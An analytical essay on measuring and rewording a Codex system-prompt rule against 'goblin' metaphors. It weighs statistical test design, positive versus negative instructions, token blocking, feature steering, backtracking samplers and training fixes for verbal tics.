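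Miller also advises against trying to get steadier results by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure and can even make the average less precise.

Four system prompts allow six pairwise comparisons for every measure. If the rule did nothing and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 26%. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes statistical models that analyse all the results together. The paper is about comparing several language models, but its methods also suit one model under several system prompts.

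Two checks borrowed from Kaplan would show whether the test works. The first compares two separate runs of the full prompt, which should show no difference. The second introduces a change that the test should detect, which for collateral suppression could be a rule such as "Never mention any animal", with no exception. If W barely changes under that rule, either the model isn't following it or the test is too weak, and a finding of no harm from the goblin sentence would be weak evidence that it is harmless.

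A finding of no change also needs a margin of error. With 200 prompts per condition and W at 0.90 in both, the margin on the difference between them is about 6 points in either direction, or somewhat less with paired analysis. This would rule out a large loss of legitimate mentions, but not a loss of one in twenty.

### Tics too rare for a small test

Unwarranted mentions are harder to measure, because even an annoying tic can be rare. If a model mentions no goblins in n independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 200 answers, that limit is 1.5%, and at a rate of just 1% a busy Codex user would see a goblin about every third day. The approximation is rough for very small samples. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* used ten answers per question, and if none of the ten mentions a goblin, the exact upper limit is 26%.

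Detecting an improvement is harder still. A test needs roughly 1,500 prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in U from 1% to 0.2%. The tester can reduce this number by choosing prompts that invite the tic, such as requests to explain an odd bug in a playful way. This makes it easier to compare system prompts, but the resulting U is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see goblins.

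A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead skip the sampling. They can give the model the start of a sentence, such as "there's a little", and read the probability of "goblin" under each system prompt. Miller recommends using probabilities for questions that a model answers in one word without reasoning first. For a longer answer, probabilities would show how strong the habit is at one point, but not how often the model reaches that point.

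OpenAI could get the most realistic figure for U by leaving the sentence out of a small random share of Codex sessions and counting creature words in both groups. It already tracked those words when it investigated the habit. Ordinary traffic would be less useful for W, because few coding requests make a creature relevant and OpenAI would first have to find them.

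## Better wording and other remedies

OpenAI wanted to stop a way of speaking, but the Codex rule bans a subject and relies on an exception to allow legitimate mentions. Most of the rule's likely problems come from that choice. A developer can reduce them by rewording the rule, and a company that controls the model can also block words during generation or change the training. Researchers usually report how well a remedy stops the unwanted words, and less often how many legitimate mentions it also stops.

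### Banning the habit instead of the subject

A rule against using creatures as metaphors would not need a relevance exception, because the model could still mention real creatures, such as pigeons on a balcony. The model would have to decide whether it was using a word figuratively, but a mistake would mostly affect the style of its answer.

The Codex prompt already does this with "seam" and "cut", which it bans only as filler. But such a rule can be too narrow. A ban on creature metaphors for software bugs would have allowed GPT-5.5 to recommend camera equipment for "goblin mode", because that metaphor doesn't describe a bug.

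The case for banning the habit rests on the logic of the wording, not on an experiment, and OpenAI's current advice only partly follows it. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions", so verbal tics have persisted since the goblins. OpenAI's suggested prompt bans "slop words or phrases like" "delve", "foster", "leverage" and "genuinely", with no exception. Read literally, it would stop a bank's assistant from explaining a company's leverage. The word "slop" suggests that OpenAI means only empty uses, and a model that reads the rule by its purpose will probably get this right. Other lines in the same prompt target a habit, such as contrasting a point with an alternative that nobody raised, so they can't remove a subject from an answer.

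The list may be unnecessary for some models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a short request for brevity works as well on that model as naming each wordy pattern. Anthropic gives no figures, and wordiness is not the same as a verbal tic, but the advice suggests that a rule against creature metaphors may not need to name six creatures.

### Saying what to do instead

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers to replace prohibitions with positive instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of telling Claude not to use Markdown. OpenAI gives the example of a support agent whose prompt forbids it, in capitals, from asking for a username or password. The improved prompt still contains a prohibition, but it also tells the agent to diagnose the problem and refer the customer to a help article instead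 of asking for those details.

Developers often write prohibitions anyway. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts written into software, found at least one negative instruction in roughly 31% of them.

The best evidence on positive wording comes from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026). Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked models to answer short questions in an exact number of words and phrased the requirement in several ways. The table gives average results for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off.

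| Wording | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |

The positive version did better than most of the negative ones, but the last row shows that "avoid" is not always harmful. In a separate comparison of nine models, a longer positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%, and a positive sentence with the number at the end lowered it to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst "avoid" sentence. When the researchers asked for an answer in a strict data format instead, the "avoid" wording did best.

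Another of their tests, which required models to use a given keyword exactly once, comes closer to collateral suppression. In six models, compliance fell from 77.4% with the positive wording to 44.3% with the "avoid" wording, mostly because the models left the word out altogether, as if it were banned. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with "avoid", so the problem depends heavily on the model.

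These results support wording instructions positively where possible. A ban on a word has no exact positive equivalent, because "name the actual fault" is a different instruction from "don't say goblin".

Anthropic has replaced a prohibition of this sort in Claude Code's prompt. It used to tell the agent to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), this was wrong for some requests, since very complex code can need a longer comment. Anthropic now tells Claude to match the "comment density, naming, and idiom" of the surrounding code. Claude can see these in the file, and the new instruction allows long comments where the project already has them.

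Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that these models don't need many of the rules that earlier models needed. But Anthropic changed many instructions at once, so the result doesn't show what effect the new line about comments had.

### Reasons, examples and emphasis

Anthropic's guide also recommends giving a reason for an instruction. It says a ban on ellipses works better if the prompt explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them, because Claude can generalise from the explanation. A reason can widen a rule as well as narrow it. The speech engine is a reason to avoid other unpronounceable symbols too, but not to remove ellipses from a file that nobody will hear. Similarly, if a model knows that a prompt bans mentioning pigeons because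 users are tired of repeated jokes, it has grounds to drop a running joke about cursed toasters too, but still discuss pigeons on a user's balcony.

Anthropic publishes no data on whether giving a reason helps, but the restaurant stories of Nunes and colleagues offer indirect evidence. In them, models took a rule's stated purpose into account, though usually less than its wording. A reason should therefore help, but it is unlikely to be enough when the instruction plainly bans all animals.

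Examples are "one of the most reliable ways" to steer Claude's format, tone and structure, according to the same guide. It recommends varied examples that cover edge cases, so that Claude doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. For a rule against a word, that means showing an allowed use as well as a forbidden one. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, negative examples made a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters "over-prudent", so that it declined more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't. Positive examples alone worked about as well as a mixture, so the study doesn't show that a rule needs both kinds. A model that small is also a poor guide to how GPT-5.5 would respond.

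Anthropic's July article is more sceptical of examples, and reports that examples of how to use a tool confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. A pair of examples about goblins carries less risk, because it only needs to show the model when goblins are relevant, not how to do a whole task.

Advice on how much emphasis to use has changed the most with newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" can make them use the tool too often, and it recommends plain phrasing instead. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Eric Provencher wrote that GPT-6 Astra follows boundaries closely, and that strong wording left over from an earlier model may make it stop where the user would want it to continue. He also warned that guidance that helps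 a smaller model such as Luna may constrain Astra too much. This can be a problem when agents running on different models read the same AGENTS.md file.

This advice concerns tools and permissions, and neither company offers a controlled comparison. In the word-count test, "never" and "do not" produced nearly the same compliance. The threshold for mentioning something probably matters more than the tone of the instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to use a memory only when "strictly necessary" made them neglect useful memories. Removing "absolutely and unambiguously" from the goblin rule would therefore probably preserve more legitimate mentions than softening "never".

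### The Codex sentence rewritten

A version of the goblin rule that follows this advice could read:

> When something is broken, name the fault. Don't use goblins, gremlins or other creatures as metaphors or jokes, because users see them in many answers and tire of them. Write normally about creatures that are part of the task, and keep technical terms such as "zombie process". For example, write "the config file has a duplicate key", not "there's a little goblin in your config file", but write "the bug is in the `Goblin` class" if that is where the bug is.

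The table shows how the two versions apply to three requests, going by their wording alone.

| Request | Original sentence | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| "Why won't my config file load?" | Forbids the goblin but allows "a cursed toaster" | Forbids the goblin and discourages the toaster, since the answer should name the fault |
| "How do I keep birds off my balcony?" | Excludes pigeons on a strict reading, because the birds could be sparrows | Allows pigeons, sparrows and the mesh size for each |
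| "Explain inheritance in programming" | Excludes the usual `Animal` class with `Dog` and `Cat`, because no animal is needed | Allows the class, since it is a literal example and not a metaphor or joke |

The rewritten version also has weaknesses. It is about three times as long as the original, and longer instructions lowered compliance in the word-count test. A developer who wanted a shorter version could keep only the first two sentences. The rewritten version still names two creatures, which could prime the model to mention them, although the evidence for that is weak. The phrase "belong to the task" also leaves some room for judgement. A model with a strong habit might treat its goblin as a technical term, and the original wording leaves less room for that.

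Only a test can show whether the new wording suppresses fewer legitimate mentions without allowing more irrelevant mentions of goblins. The new wording would be easy to add as another system prompt in the experiment that measures the original.

### Four ways to enforce a ban

Candussio and colleagues compared an instruction with stronger forms of control in a study of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious clues and others try to guess it. The researchers took 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked models for descriptions of up to 30 words. A description complied if it avoided the forbidden words, any words related to them, and the answer itself.

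They enforced the ban in four ways:

- Instruction: the prompt listed the forbidden words.
- Blocking in advance: before the model started, a program gave every token that might begin a forbidden or related word a probability of zero.
- Blocking during writing: the program let the model write freely, checked each completed word, and went back to replace any that was forbidden.
- Feature steering: the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many simpler components called features. They found the feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the internal state away from it as the model wrote. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

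| Method | Gemma-3-4b | Gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | Gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Blocking during writing | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The instruction did well for such a simple method. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, it even beat both kinds of blocking, because the model included the answer in its descriptions more often when words were blocked. With blocking during writing, 12.4% of its descriptions contained the answer, compared with 2.1% under the instruction. The prompt never told the models not to say the answer, so blocking the obvious clues seems to have pushed the model towards the answer itself, the one obvious word that remained.

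### Whether instructed models are too cautious

Candussio and colleagues suggest that models following an instruction write "overly cautious, informationally sparse descriptions". Blocking, they think, pushes models towards more precise paraphrases.

To test how informative the descriptions were, the researchers had the same two models guess the answers from their own descriptions and from each other's. One measure was how often the answer's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, this happened for 24.7% of the cards with no ban, 11.3% with the instruction, about 17% with either kind of blocking and 21.1% with steering. The descriptions written with no ban had an unfair advantage because they could use the best clues. Comparing the instruction with blocking is fairer, and the gap between them is about 12 cards out of 194.

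People also found it hardest to guess the answer from the instructed descriptions. Eight annotators guessed correctly from 38.1% of the blocked descriptions, 31.0% of the steered ones and 23.4% of the instructed ones. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. If blocked and instructed descriptions were equally hard to guess from, a gap as large as the 15 points between them would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Leaked answers may explain some of the gap. Averaged over the models, about 10% of blocked descriptions and 2% of instructed ones contained the answer. If the annotators saw leaks at those rates, the leaks could account for up to 8 of the 15 points.

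The paper also describes the guessing scores as "broadly stable" across methods and concludes that compliance did not reduce quality, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about overcautious descriptions. The data fit a modest loss of information under the instruction, but the sample is too small to be sure, and the researchers did not measure caution directly. But the loss isn't inevitable. When people had time to write their own descriptions, 97.5% of them complied, and other people guessed 85% of the answers.

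The other methods damaged the text. The model switched out of Italian in 6% of the blocked descriptions and 45% of the steered ones. For "semolina", steering produced a description of a hard bump on the skin, and blocking produced a description of a salty drop of liquid.

Every Taboo card forbids the words a good description most needs, so a rule with an "unless relevant" clause would have allowed nearly all of them. The study can therefore rank methods by how strongly they enforce a ban, but it can't show how well they would respect an exception. Blocking words in advance and steering allow no exceptions, so they would suppress "pigeon" as strongly in an answer about pigeons as in one about a database. An instruction at least gives the model a chance to tell the two apart.

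### Blocking words but leaving a way through

Blocking in advance can also remove words that nobody meant to ban. One Taboo card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, so the program blocked 2,171 tokens that overlapped with its parts, including the start of *larghezza*, the Italian for "width". A similar block on "cat" in a coding agent would remove "category" and `catch`, a keyword in many programming languages. A blocklist also can't express a catch-all, so someone would have to write out every animal.

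A program that goes back and replaces words can be more selective. Paech, Roush and colleagues built one for overused expressions such as "voice barely above a whisper" (*Antislop*, 2025). When a banned expression appears, the program returns to where the expression began and multiplies the probability of its first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. When s is below 1, the model can still use the expression if it has no good alternative, so an essay about tapestries can include "tapestry".

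This soft ban works as a kind of relevance test. The example below assumes that s is 0.2, which divides the probability by 100, and that each word is a single token. The starting probabilities are invented, and the results leave out the effect of a further filter that removes very unlikely words.

| Sentence | Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a little ___ in your config file" | goblin | 30% | 0.4% |
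| "The bug is in the ___ class" | Goblin | 99.9% | 91% |
| "A 50 mm mesh keeps out ___" | pigeons | 60% | 1.5% |

The program removes the tic and keeps the class name, which is what OpenAI wanted. But it would probably also replace "pigeons" with "birds", which would make the sentence false, because sparrows can get through a 50 mm mesh. The method tests whether the model has another likely word, and that word may be worse.

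In tests on creative writing with Gemma-3-12b, Paech and colleagues' program removed every banned expression while slightly improving quality. With ordinary token blocking, quality fell to 28 out of 100 when the list reached 8,000 patterns. These results don't show how many legitimate uses survived. Frequent backtracking also reduced the program's generation speed by 69% to 96%. A company could tolerate the slowdown for a short list of creatures, since the program would rarely have to backtrack, but ordinary Codex users don't control how OpenAI generates text.

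### Changes to training

Removing the reward for creature metaphors suppresses fewer legitimate mentions than the other remedies, because it doesn't penalise any subject. It also addresses the cause instead of targeting particular words. But a company has to find the cause first, and removing only part of it may not be enough. OpenAI attributed a fall in creature words in GPT-5.4 to retiring the Nerdy personality, but the words became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI published its account before releasing any models trained after the fix, so it has no figures on whether the fix worked.

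Filtering out training examples that contain creature words is cruder, because it can discard good answers about animals along with the tics. A safer filter would remove an example only when it uses the creature as a metaphor, and a language model could do most of the sorting.

Another approach is to train a model to avoid whatever subject a prompt names. In 2024, Castricato and colleagues called the failure to do this the "Pink Elephant problem". They had a model rewrite replies that mentioned a forbidden subject, then trained a Llama 2 model to prefer the rewritten versions. The trained model avoided named subjects about as well as GPT-4. This work is mostly of historical interest, since the recent models in Vasileva's test already avoided a single forbidden word 98% of the time. When a rule allows a subject if it is relevant, such training could be harmful if every example rewarded avoidance.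 The model would also need examples in which the subject is relevant and the better reply mentions it.

Paech and colleagues instead trained a model to avoid specific expressions. Each training example is a passage that stops just before an overused word. The example labels that word as the wrong continuation and several alternatives as right ones. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the wrong continuation is "Elara", and the right ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the unwanted word's score by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other words, to limit side effects.

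This method removed 83% to 92% of the overused expressions and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer one continuation over another, removed 80% to 82% of them and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points.

For goblins, a training example could end at "there's a little", with "goblin" as the wrong continuation and "typo" or "mistake" as right ones. Since each example includes its context, the model could in principle learn to stop using "goblin" as a metaphor but still use it for a game character. But the automatic process creates an example wherever a banned expression appears, even where it belongs. A developer would have to remove those examples, or the training would teach the model to avoid legitimate mentions too. That mistake would be hard for users to undo, unlike a line in a prompt.

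### When to use an instruction

An instruction is still the sensible choice when the model is already trained, the habit is visible and the developer needs a quick fix. It may be the only choice for a user or a company that builds on someone else's model. It is also the easiest remedy to test and reverse, and the only one that lets the developer explain what the exception is for.

But an instruction can remain in place after the habit it was meant to stop has mostly disappeared. Suppose a later model mentions creatures out of place in only 0.5% of answers without the rule and 0.1% with it. Over 10,000 requests, the rule would prevent about 40 unwarranted mentions, compared with about 790 in the earlier invented example, and might still suppress 20 legitimate ones. It would be worth keeping only if losing a legitimate mention were less than twice as bad as seeing an unwarranted one.

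Anthropic's developer guide offers a sample prompt that forbids lists unless the items are truly discrete and a list is the best option, or the user asks for one. Anthropic warns that this prompt "can suppress structure the content needs" on Claude Fable 5.1, because that model already uses less formatting than earlier ones. It tells developers using that model to remove the prompt or replace it with a shorter rule.
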